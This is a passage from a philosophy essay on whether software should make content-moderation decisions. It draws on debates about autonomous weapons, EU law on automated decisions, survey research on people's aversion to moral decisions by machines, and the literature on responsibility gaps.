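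A platform can't solve this by denying hearings only to the guilty, because hearings help establish who is guilty, just as trials do in court.

Having people hear appeals also takes far less time than having them make every decision. Suppose all 18,000 wrongly treated users appeal, along with one in ten of the other 92,000. Five minutes on each of these 27,200 appeals comes to about 2,270 hours, while only 30 seconds on each of the million flagged posts comes to about 8,330 hours. A real platform might get many more appeals from people who broke the rules, and fewer from people who didn't. But Sewell's claim that human moderation isn't feasible is much more convincing about first decisions than about appeals.

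### Permission to kill and permission to remove

The argument from respect has a counterpart in the debate about weapons. Skerker and colleagues ask why it might be wrong for a machine to kill a soldier whom a human enemy would have been allowed to kill.

The argument starts with why a human enemy is allowed to kill. Soldiers, like everyone else, have a right not to be killed. By becoming soldiers, they give up part of that right to enemy soldiers who keep to the rules of war, and in return they may kill those enemies on the same terms. This explains why a soldier wounded in a fair fight has no complaint against the person who shot him. It also means that soldiers on both sides may fight, whichever side has the just cause, a doctrine called the moral equality of combatants.

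Skerker and colleagues then argue that people can give up such a right only to a being that can have duties. Anyone with permission to kill has to judge when to use it and when to hold back. That requires acting intentionally, responding to reasons, having important interests of one's own and appreciating those of others. Small children, dogs and machines don't qualify. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon therefore hands the killing over to something the enemy soldiers never allowed to kill them. They compare the officer to an accountant who has permission to see a client's finances but sends the client's papers to another firm. A soldier wounded by the weapon could reasonably resent the officer.

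They don't think better technology would help. They argue that understanding what a life is worth requires caring about one's own life and projects, knowing that one will die, and realising that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. A weapon might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do without understanding any of this. Soldiers break those laws partly because they mistake a camera for a gun or react too slowly, and a machine could avoid such errors without being any better at moral judgment.

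This argument avoids a difficulty with the one about acting for the right reasons. Skerker and colleagues think what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the soldier uses it in a given case. A defender of human moderators could likewise admit that some reviewers act out of spite or to meet a quota, but say that the user's post was at least judged by someone capable of acting for moral reasons.

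The argument is harder to apply to content removal in other respects. A user who joins a platform allows it to remove posts that break its rules, and this permission may cover removal by software. Skerker and colleagues don't think soldiers expressly agree to anything, but users do, and the terms they accept can state that software will enforce the rules. People often allow others to act through machines. For example, a patient may agree to eye surgery with a laser that follows the movements of her eye and corrects its own aim. She gives permission to the surgeon, and it doesn't matter that the laser has no duties.

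Skerker and colleagues could reply that a device which chooses its own targets is no longer just the surgeon's tool. They may be right, but it is hard to see what would stop the patient from agreeing to the operation if she understood how the device worked and still wanted to go ahead. A better reply is that platform users don't freely agree to much, since few read the terms and they can't negotiate. This is a good objection to the terms, but it applies equally to terms that let human moderators remove whatever they like.

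Skerker and colleagues also claim too little to justify a ban. They aim to explain why many people find killing by machines repugnant, but they take no position on whether this kind of objection outweighs better results.

In *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, Brand (2023) argues for a complete ban on these weapons. He thinks a moral duty has equal authority over everyone it concerns. A civilian who demands that a soldier spare her must accept that the soldier could demand the same if their positions were reversed. Brand infers that the two sides must be the same kind of being. He argues that machines will never be concerned with death as humans are, so they can never share the duties of war with humans, however capable they become.

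Brand considers the objection that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties by 10%. He answers that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy, so armies could save lives by changing their strategy. But an army could do that and also use the weapons, and his answer gives no reason to forgo the additional lives the weapons might save. His condition also seems too strict for content removal. A company can't change places with a user and isn't afraid of dying, yet most people think companies have duties to their customers. If Brand said that these duties belong to the company's staff, he would have to explain why the staff can't use software to fulfil them.

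### An explanation, a hearing or a human decision

Suppose software removes the footage and sends the user an accurate explanation: three survivors' faces are visible 40 seconds into the video, the rule protects identifiable survivors, and he may post a version with the faces blurred. For most removals, respect probably requires no more than an explanation like this. The user learns the rule and how to comply with it, which is more than many people learn from a human official.

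But an explanation gives the user no chance to answer. He may know something the platform doesn't, for example that the survivors wanted the world to see their faces. A language model could process his reply and restore the footage. Someone who holds the outcome view will say that the user then has everything a hearing could give him.

The case for a human reviewer is stronger when the user objects to the rule itself instead of offering new facts. He may accept that the footage breaks the rule but argue that the rule is unjust because it hides evidence of a crime to protect people who never asked for protection. Skerker and colleagues quote the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks due process lets people challenge a rule, or its use in their own case, by appealing to human understanding. To hear this objection properly, a reviewer must be able to recognise an injustice and do something about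 it. Current software is usually thought unable to recognise injustice, though whether it can depends on what understanding a moral reason involves. But a human reviewer whose screen offers only "remove" and "restore" can't do much about an unjust rule unless she can pass the complaint on to the people who wrote it.

Having a person make the first decision adds less than one might expect. A moderator who watches the footage for 30 seconds and removes the post has heard nothing from the user. If respect consists in exchanging reasons, an automated removal followed by a prompt and serious hearing shows the user more respect than a human removal without a hearing.

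A human decision beforehand matters more when a hearing afterwards would come too late. A dead soldier can't appeal, so anyone who thinks soldiers are entitled to a human judgment has to demand it before the attack. A platform can usually restore a post, but if it restores footage of an air strike the day after a parliament votes on whether to keep arming the air force responsible, the user has lost most of what he wanted. When delay would destroy a post's value, the platform has a reason to let a person decide before the post is removed, or to put it behind a warning screen until somebody has heard the user.

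If the platform owes the hearing to the user, the user can decline it. Someone appealing the removal of her own intimate pictures may prefer that no stranger look at them. This suggests that platforms should offer users a human reviewer without forcing one on them. The right to decline also distinguishes this requirement from premise 2, which applies to a significant moral decision whether or not the person affected cares who makes it.

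Leaving the footage up may put the survivors in danger, and they have at least as good a claim to a hearing as the user who posted it.

### What European law requires

Two European laws give people some right to human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on her or "similarly significantly affects" her.

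The right has three exceptions. An organisation may make the decision automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

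Article 22 therefore allows machines to make decisions that have no significant effects, as well as significant decisions that fall under an exception. It also doesn't apply where software gives advice but a person really makes the decision. Losing an account she depends on might well affect a trader significantly enough for the article to apply, though losing one joke probably wouldn't affect the comedian that much. If the platform could show that automatic closure was necessary for its contract with the trader, software could still close her account without a person deciding first, but she could insist that a person look at the case afterwards.

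The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law published on 19 November 2025, would amend Article 22, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. Under the amendment, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns for stronger protection.

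The amendment may not become law. The first compromise draft from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a final text, the existing Article 22 applies.

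The Digital Services Act deals with content removal more directly. Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means to decide. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint rules.

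Article 20(6) applies only to complaints, so it allows the first removal to be fully automated, however serious it is. Software may also help to decide the complaint. The word "supervision" doesn't settle how much the staff must do themselves, and a hurried employee who approves whatever the software recommends may not exercise any real control. But for complaints from users in the EU, the provision rules out what happened in the Al-Shifa case, where Meta's systems rejected the appeal without human review. People who report a post can complain too, so survivors who asked the platform to remove the footage could challenge a decision to leave it up.

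The Digital Services Act turns much of Sewell's ideal into a legal duty. Platforms must publish their rules, give reasons and involve people in appeals, and they can't argue that their other obligations matter more. The duty is expensive, given that users have appealed 165 million decisions. But platforms can still remove dangerous posts automatically, which was Sewell's best reason for tolerating systems that fall short of the ideal.

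### Public attitudes to moral decisions by machines

Many people share the feeling that Skerker and colleagues tried to explain. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies that measured it in online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, participants were randomly assigned to read about a decision by a person or a machine. They then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decider to make such decisions.

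The table gives the average ratings and the number of people recruited, including those Bigman and Gray excluded for failing comprehension questions. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect size for the fifth study is an estimate from the published averages and spreads.

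| Decision | People recruited | Human decider | Machine decider | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Drone strike, with a good or a bad result | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 | about 1.5 |
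| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

Participants thought the machines were less able to think than the humans and much less able to feel, and these perceptions statistically explained at least part of the aversion. In the study of successful surgery, only the perceived ability to think did.

The aversion persisted when the decision turned out well, so it isn't just a reaction to bad results. But one success is weak evidence that a decision-maker is reliable. A participant who read that the machine chose surgery and the child recovered could reasonably have thought the machine got lucky.

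Bigman and Gray's last three studies tested ways to reduce the aversion, using the surgery example. When 100 people could choose who made the decision, 4 chose the machine, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor advised by the machine. Giving the machine an expressive voice and having it claim to feel emotions made little difference to how acceptable people found it (2.43, compared with 2.29 for a flat voice).

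Stating the machine's success rate had a large effect, but only when people could compare it with the doctor's. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose the machine, compared with 72% when the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. The other 28% chose a doctor who would fail five times as often, though they may not have believed the figures. When participants rated only one decider, a higher success rate made no significant difference. They rated an average doctor slightly above an expert machine (2.94 to 2.63), but this gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

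Later studies of related attitudes have had mixed results. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants felt more anger and fear, and less sympathy, towards an AI than towards a human driver. Some of the experts interviewed for *‘That’s just weird’* doubted that self-driving cars should make life-and-death decisions, because the cars lack empathy or gut feeling. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated the moral agency of 14 AI systems. The highest-rated, a self-driving Tesla, scored about the same as a chimpanzee and lower than a corporation or an adult human.

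Other results suggest that the aversion depends on the task. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports two preregistered experiments in which a human judge and an AI gave conflicting judgments. People were about as likely to defer to the AI as to the judge. The researchers suggest that people may value objectivity in criminal trials, but they also think the unusual set-up could explain the result. People also seem to tolerate forced medication when a human orders it but not when a machine does, yet they accept both human and machine nurses who disobey orders to protect a patient's autonomy.

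People may be more willing to take moral advice from software. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, business students and ethics experts rated advice from language models as highly as advice from a human expert. But in four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett found that people expect artificial moral advisers to favour the greatest total benefit and distrust advisers who do (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*).

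These attitudes can't establish what a platform owes its users. If surveys found that most patients disliked being operated on by women, it wouldn't follow that hospitals owed them male surgeons. The aversion to machines might likewise be a prejudice, or a sensible fear of unreliable technology that fades as the technology improves. The participants were also mostly judging life-and-death decisions about other people. Bigman and Gray didn't ask anyone about losing a post or having software reject an appeal.

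Attitudes can still affect what counts as respect, because respect depends partly on convention. Most people would be insulted to be fired by text message, and an employer who knows this has a reason to do it in person, even though the text would contain the same information. If users feel the same about having software answer their complaints, a platform has a similar reason to let them speak to someone. That reason would weaken if people came to see automated answers as normal. Even then, a user who wants to argue that the rule itself is unjust would need somebody who can understand the argument and change the rule.

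## Who answers for the decision

The user may want someone to blame as well as someone to listen. Suppose software wrongly removes the air-strike footage, which is the main evidence in a court case, and the platform restores it only after the court has dismissed the case. The engineers say they never chose to remove his video, the policy team says its rule protected the video, and reproaching the software would achieve nothing.

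*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, quotes the argument on a 1979 IBM slide that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. If that inference is sound, it supports premise 2 without appealing to the decider's reasons or to respect for the user.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The software is causally responsible for the removal, just as a storm can be for a flood. Blameworthiness requires more, because it has to be fair to resent or punish someone for what happened. Liability is an obligation to pay for harm or repair it, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong. A brewery, however careful, may have to compensate a customer for a contaminated bottle. Someone may also have a duty to give an account, which means explaining what happened and responding to criticism. A minister may owe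 parliament an account of a mistake by a civil servant she has never met.

A responsibility gap is a case in which harm is done and no one can fairly be held responsible. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on self-driving cars that distinguishes gaps in blame, compensation and public explanation. The report also lists two gaps that concern the future, in which nobody has a duty to prevent the harm or nobody is disposed to take responsibility for it. One kind of gap can occur without the others, so the user whose case collapsed might get compensation and a full explanation even if nobody deserves blame.

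### Strawson on resentment

Much of the debate about blame goes back to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson observed that someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you resent only the second person. On his view, to hold someone responsible is to be prone to attitudes like resentment and gratitude towards them. People drop or soften these attitudes when they learn that the person slipped or is a small child.

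Oimann and Tollon write in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that philosophers before Strawson commonly assumed that the facts about who is responsible determine whom people may blame. Strawson reversed the order, so that the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. An obvious objection is that toddlers wouldn't become responsible if most people started blaming them. Strawson's followers usually answer that resentment also has to fit the person it is directed at, and that it doesn't fit toddlers.

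Resentment of machines may not be appropriate either, though people do feel something like it. The Gradient describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Participants had to find seven items to win. The game was set up so that everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Many were visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards 65% said Robovie was accountable to some degree, while nobody said that of a vending machine. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so any resentment should have been directed at them.

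Whether a gap seems possible depends partly on whether an author starts from people's capacities or from the practice of holding people responsible. Authors who believe in the gap start from capacities, such as control, and find that nobody has them. Those who start from the practice tend to think that people can adapt it to new technology, and Oimann and Tollon found none who believes that machines create a gap. Adapting the practice is plausible for liability and explanation, since a legislature can decide who must pay and who must report, but it is harder to see how anyone could decide that an innocent engineer deserves resentment.

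### How the gap opens

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies how a device behaves, and the user takes over control. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes neither is to blame. If a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

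Matthias thinks that machines that learn disrupt this division. A lift might adapt to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error, and one day leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at great cost. The people who run the building wouldn't have told it to do this. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the failure, because the lift would have changed its own settings since the sale. The failure wouldn't be a defect in the usual sense either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

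Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. They also built it to make choices they couldn't predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander's orders influenced what the weapon did but didn't determine it. Sparrow thinks the weapon itself can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires a kind of suffering that could move people to pity. He doubts that any machine will ever be capable of such suffering.

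The shared argument has four steps.

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who make and use a learning system may lack control or foresight when it makes a particular decision.
3. Nobody can fairly blame the system.
4. So there are harms for which nobody is to blame.

Matthias concludes that society can't realistically give up learning machines and must find some way to deal with the gap. Sparrow concludes that armies must not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for each death. He thinks soldiers owe their enemies at least that much respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed a family member and why.

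Neither version applies easily to content removal. If a classifier stops learning before the platform deploys it, engineers can test the same version the platform will use, which they couldn't do with the lift. They can run a thousand war videos through it and count the mistakes, even though they can't read its reasons from its millions of internal numbers. Sparrow also accepts that an officer who fires a weapon with little autonomy remains responsible, as with long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. He compares more advanced weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices to escape their commander's control but don't understand enough to deserve blame. A classifier that scores footage has no aims or values, so on Sparrow's account it is like the artillery.

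The Gradient's essay challenges step 3. On its account, a military robot would respond to blame with "machine guilt", representing what it had done as wrong and changing its later behaviour without feeling pain. But an email filter already changes its behaviour when a user marks a message as "not spam", and nobody thinks the user is blaming it. The robot would also need to understand the criticism as criticism, and whether it could depends on what moral agency requires.

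### Alrawashdeh's case for blame

Alrawashdeh adopts Strawson's account and explains why having no one to blame would matter even if computers made fewer mistakes. A victim may find it empowering to tell a wrongdoer face to face, "you have wronged me", and doing so can help her come to terms with the harm. Public recognition of a wrong can also lead people to put it right. Saying this to a computer would make no more sense than saying it to a heart attack. For this reason, Alrawashdeh would let computers apply rules but not set them.

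Alrawashdeh's division between setting and applying rules identifies someone to blame when software correctly applies a bad rule. If the platform had banned all images of corpses, the user could blame the policy team for the loss of his evidence. But in his case the rule was good and the software misapplied it. When a nurse misreads sound guidelines, the nurse is to blame, not the people who wrote them. When software misapplies a sound rule, the division leaves the user with nobody to confront, even though such errors may be the most common complaint about automated removal.

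She ends with a better answer, that computers should decide only if the decision traces back to a person willing to take responsibility for what the computer does. That condition covers misapplied rules as well as bad ones. It also resembles the mildest version of the agent requirement.

### Older gaps

People suffered harms that were nobody's fault long before learning machines existed. Committees also create what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that no one contributes enough to deserve much blame. Oimann and Tollon call the debate about machines "old wine in new bottles". According to Danaher, the philosopher Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that machines create a responsibility gap at all. Tigard thinks that either responsibility for a machine's action traces back to a person or the demand for someone to blame was mistaken.

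The invented example with a million flagged posts gives some support to this reply. The human reviewers wrongly removed 27,000 permitted posts and the machine removed 18,000. Suppose a third of the reviewers' mistakes were careless or spiteful, and the rest were honest errors. Human review then leaves 18,000 users with nobody to blame, as many as the machine does. It also harms 9,000 others, who can blame a reviewer. It would be strange to choose human review for the sake of those 9,000, since most of them would presumably rather have kept their posts.

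Sparrow answers that occasional accidents differ from a method that typically leaves nobody responsible. An army that chooses such a method shows that it doesn't care who answers for the dead. This is a good reply to Tigard, because it may be wrong to set up a system so that there will never be a culprit, even if it is a mistake to demand one after the event. But the reply has much less force against a platform that tests its software, investigates complaints and names the manager in charge.

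### Answering for the risk

According to Oimann and Tollon's summary, Johannes Himmelreich thinks the gap closes once people are clear about what control means. A commander who decides whether to deploy an autonomous weapon controls the risk of harm, even though he may not control whom it harms. A platform controls the risk of wrongful removal in the same way. In the invented example, it can predict that about 18,000 users will lose permitted posts, though not which users.

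Matthias anticipated this point, writing that knowing how often lifts fail is no guarantee against a particular failure, and so doesn't settle who is responsible. He is right that nobody becomes responsible for stranding this executive on this day just because the failure rate is known, but someone who knew the rate may still be responsible for installing the lift. Suppose a manager lets a reliable classifier remove posts it scores as 80% likely to break the rules. She knows that one in five posts with that score is permitted. If one of those turns out to be evidence of a war crime, she can't claim that such a mistake was unforeseeable.

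The reply is limited because someone who takes a reasonable risk does nothing wrong. A surgeon who recommends an operation that kills one patient in a thousand isn't to blame when a patient dies, provided the alternatives were worse. Similarly, a platform that chose the most accurate system available and tested it properly may deserve no blame for the 18,000 removals. It would still have to explain why it chose that system and what it did about the errors.

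Danaher discusses a stronger claim by the philosopher Di Nucci, that people who delegate a decision keep all of their responsibility for the result. If hospital managers let a machine allocate the budget and the allocation goes badly, Di Nucci thinks they are as responsible as if they had chosen it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the later decision is not. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide their land needn't share the blame if he divides it unfairly. That seems right about the arbitrator, who can himself be blamed, but managers who use a machine can't pass the blame on to it. Danaher's reply shows that delegation can reduce the managers' responsibility, but leaves open whether anyone takes on the responsibility they lose.

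### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another proposal is that someone agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept it for military robots. A platform could likewise appoint a senior executive to answer for automated removals. The user would know whom to confront, and the executive would have a strong reason to prevent the system's mistakes.

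However, agreeing to accept blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. If a mother offers to take the blame for her adult son's burglary, the neighbours may admire her, but they have no more reason to resent her than before. Sparrow similarly objects to holding commanders responsible for machines they didn't control, because this risks punishing them unfairly. Consent can, though, make someone liable and create a duty to explain. An executive who agrees to compensate users and explain mistakes must then do so, even if she did nothing wrong.

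The philosopher Trystan Goetze, writing for the Blog of the APA, thinks such duties can arise without an agreement. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents should apologise, explain and help repair it, even if they couldn't have controlled or foreseen what the child did. They have these duties because part of their identity is bound up with the child, which Goetze calls "moral entanglement". Developers and the staff who deploy a system are entangled with it through their professional roles, so they should explain its decisions, apologise for its errors and correct them. If they can't explain how it decides, they should replace it.

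The proposal fits a small team better than a large platform, where thousands of people have a professional connection with the software. When that many people share a duty to apologise, it may be that nobody does. Naming one executive to answer for the software solves that problem, but only if she can change the system or turn it off. Otherwise she just takes the anger for decisions other people make.

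### Gaps worth having

Danaher argues that a responsibility gap is sometimes an advantage. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and neither clearly outweighs the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she has failed the other. People can deny that such choices are tragic, take responsibility for them and live with the guilt, or hand them to someone else. Handing them over usually moves the burden to that person. Danaher's example is Facebook's moderators, who spare other users from seeing traumatic material but suffer from seeing it themselves.

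A machine feels no guilt, so it can take over a tragic choice without suffering. Danaher thinks people get the full benefit of delegating the choice only if they stop looking for someone to bear responsibility for it. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take account of the considerations on both sides. He also thinks people should keep making enough difficult decisions themselves that they don't lose the ability.

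Deciding whether to remove the air-strike footage may be a tragic choice if removing it hides a crime and leaving it up endangers survivors. A moderator who chose in good faith shouldn't have to carry the guilt for years, and it would be unfair for the public to turn on her. But a platform could protect her from unfair blame without replacing her with software, by having two people decide and keeping their names private. Much of moderators' distress comes from watching the videos. Software can spare them that even if an executive remains fully responsible for what it removes, so this benefit doesn't depend on a responsibility gap.

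Danaher considers the objection that companies will use responsibility gaps to avoid blame. Rubel and colleagues call this "agency laundering", which means obscuring one's own responsibility by handing a decision to something else. Their example is Facebook's response to antisemitic adverts that its algorithms had helped to place. The company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had already happened. A platform that could call any wrongful removal a tragic choice would have an equally convenient excuse. Most wrongful removals are simple errors rather than tragic choices, as when a classifier mistakes a trader's announcement for spam.

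### What the platform can answer for

These replies fit different versions of the user's case, depending on why the platform removed the footage.

| Why the footage came down | Who may be to blame |
|---|---|
| The rule had no exemption for evidence of abuses | Those who wrote and approved the rule |
| A manager lowered the threshold without checking its effect on war footage | The manager |
| Software that had passed careful tests mistook dust on survivors' faces for blood | Probably nobody, the first time |
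| A reviewer rejected the appeal without watching the video | The reviewer, or whoever gave her ten seconds to decide |

Only the third version leaves a gap in blame, and that gap may not last, because such gaps are partly under the company's control. Once a hundred users have complained about the same error, the company can foresee the next one, and somebody is at fault if it does nothing. A company that never investigates complaints can't plead ignorance either, because it chose not to find out.

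In all four versions the company can restore the footage, pay for some of the harm and explain what happened. Whether it can deserve blame as a company depends on whether companies are moral agents, but it can do these things either way. The explanation may be difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account when something goes wrong, and that the more complex the system, the harder it is to say who was responsible. A platform can make this easier by recording which version of the software made each decision, what threshold it used and who approved that threshold.

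Even if the company gives a full account and nobody deserves resentment, the user may still feel cheated. He is in the same position as someone whose house burns down because of an electrical fault no inspector could have found. This is a real loss, but it only weakly supports premise 2, because a careful human reviewer's honest mistake would leave him in the same position.

### Having a person sign off

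A company might try to close the gap by having a person approve every removal that the software recommends. Matthias rejected this remedy for a program that diagnosed lung cancer in places with no pathologist, since a place that had an expert to check each diagnosis wouldn't need the program. Platforms have reviewers, so the remedy is possible for them, but expensive. In the invented example, the software recommended 110,000 removals, and reviewers who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 920 hours.

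A reviewer's approval means little if she depends on the software for her view of the case. Sparrow describes fighter pilots whose computers turn radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if the icon is wrong he may have no way of knowing. A reviewer who sees a still image, a highlighted word and the label "graphic violence, 96%" is in a similar position.

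People also tend to accept what machines recommend, which is known as automation bias. Danaher cites studies of this bias and explains it as a way of saving mental effort. *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil* (Berber, 2023) discusses earlier work in which Danaher compared a person who merely goes along with a system's recommendations to someone using a rubber stamp. Automation bias is a problem for the arrangement that most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred, a doctor with a machine adviser, because the doctor may be less independent than they seem.

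Fear of blame can make the tendency worse. Berber worries that people will accept recommendations they disagree with, because they would bear more responsibility for a mistake if they had rejected the machine's advice. Suppose a reviewer gets *F* units of blame for following a wrong recommendation and *O* units for overriding a right one. If she wants to avoid blame, she will override the software only when she thinks its chance of being wrong is greater than *O*/(*O* + *F*). If overriding a right recommendation brings four times as much blame as following a wrong one, she has to be more than 80% sure. But if a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a missed violation, as in the invented example, she ought to reject a removal whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in three. When she puts that chance between one in three and 80%, she will approve removals that she ought to reject.

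Sign-off can make the results worse. Suppose reviewers correctly spare a quarter of the 18,000 permitted posts but also wrongly spare one in ten of the 92,000 posts that break the rule. That leaves 13,500 wrongful removals and 17,200 missed violations, and the total cost rises slightly, from 44,000 to 44,200. If they wrongly spare only one in 20, it falls to 39,600. A platform can check which case is closer to the truth by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

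Requiring a person to sign off on decisions gives others someone to blame, even when it doesn't improve the decisions. Danaher describes Elish's argument that self-driving systems can create "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the user of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, although she had no say in its design. A moderator who approves 900 removals a day could take the blame for a platform in the same way, which would be unfair to her and would hide the responsibility gap.

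The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control, an idea that comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the reasons that matter to the people it should serve. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in its design or use understands both what it can do and her own responsibility for what it does.

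Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Software might satisfy both if it reliably applied the exemption for evidence of abuses and its manager knew its weaknesses and could switch it off. A system that failed to apply the exemption would fail the tracking condition even if a reviewer approved every decision. The proposal is most convincing when software applies a clear rule. Whose reasons the software should respond to is less clear when it has to weigh survivors' safety against the value of evidence, because the policy team, the survivors and the user may want different things.

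A platform that wants its reviewers to exercise real control could give them enough time and information, and have them record their own view before they see the software's. Berber cites Baum and colleagues, who say the system must also give the reviewer reasons she can assess. Berber doubts that complex systems can always do this. Berber also worries that waiting for a person may lead to deaths in medicine, but few removals are that urgent.

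### Less harm or more moral agency

Berber also worries about systems that make high-stakes decisions with less harm than people do. If people defer to these systems and stop seeing themselves as responsible, they may become moral patients, beings that others can help or harm but that don't act morally themselves. Humanity would then have to choose between a world with less harm and one in which people remain moral agents.

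Berber compares this choice to the old theological problem of why a good and all-powerful God would allow evil. One answer, which the philosopher Alvin Plantinga developed, is that God gave people free will, and that its value outweighs the evil they do with it. Someone who accepts that answer might also think that making moral decisions is valuable enough to justify the harm people cause by making them badly. She notes that the cases differ, since people who stopped making moral decisions could start again.

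Another difference is that, in Berber's dilemma, the people who benefit from exercising moral agency are often not the ones harmed by it. If a moderator uses her judgement and leaves up a threat that software would have removed, she has had the chance to act as a moral agent, but somebody else gets hurt. Few patients would accept a less accurate diagnosis so that their doctor could develop as a moral agent. People have a much better claim to make their own mistakes when they suffer most of the consequences themselves.

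Berber considers three responses to the dilemma: handing decisions over to machines, banning the machines, or keeping people involved with machines as advisers. She finds the third most attractive in theory but sees practical difficulties with human sign-off. She suggests deciding separately for each use, since saving hundreds of lives might justify automation where extra profit would not. She points out that people already give up some moral agency when they let courts settle their disputes. But judges are human, so this transfers moral decisions from some people to others. The comparison shows that individuals can reasonably give up certain decisions, but not that humanity as a whole can.

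Her dilemma also assumes that responsibility will disappear once machines decide. She expects the doctor to say she trusted a better system, the engineers to say they did their best, and the legislators to say the alternative was worse. This is a plausible prediction about people's excuses, but Berber presents it as speculation, and laws that name someone to answer for the system could make it false. People would also still have to make moral decisions about which choices to hand over, how to check the results and when to take a system out of use.

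Automating content removal would probably take little moral agency from a contractor who follows a checklist for eight hours a day. It could take much more from volunteers who run a neighbourhood forum and have to work out together how much rudeness to put up with. Automation might save them time and prevent some harm, but they would lose practice in settling disagreements with people they live among. A large platform has a different reason to keep some people in practice. It needs staff who can judge war footage without the software's help so that they can tell when the software gets it wrong.

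## What moral autonomy and moral agency consist in

A reviewer who can judge war footage without the software's help clearly seems to be a morally autonomous agent. It is less clear whether a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends is one, or whether the company that employs them both is. Whether they satisfy the agent requirement depends on the standard for moral autonomy, and philosophers have proposed several.

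### Giving oneself the moral law

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". The philosopher Carissa Véliz explains in *Moral zombies* (2021) that Kant thought people need no outside authority to tell them what morality demands, because they can recognise the right thing to do and impose it on themselves. On the usual reading, this requires the ability to act on principles and not just on impulse, to test whether everyone could act on the same principle, and to act on the result even when one would rather do something else.

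Suppose a moderator is tempted to remove a rival's post by labelling it as spam. Her trick works only because people trust the label, and nobody would trust it if every moderator did this. She therefore can't want everyone to act on her principle. If she leaves the post alone for this reason, she is governing herself in Kant's sense. She can also govern herself while following her employer's rules, if she has judged that she ought to follow them. If she removes the post, she still has moral autonomy, which is why she deserves blame.

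Kant thought that the moral law applies to every rational being, not only to humans, so his standard doesn't exclude machines by definition. But he also thought that a rational being must regard itself as free when it decides what to do, and it is unclear whether something without consciousness could regard itself as anything.

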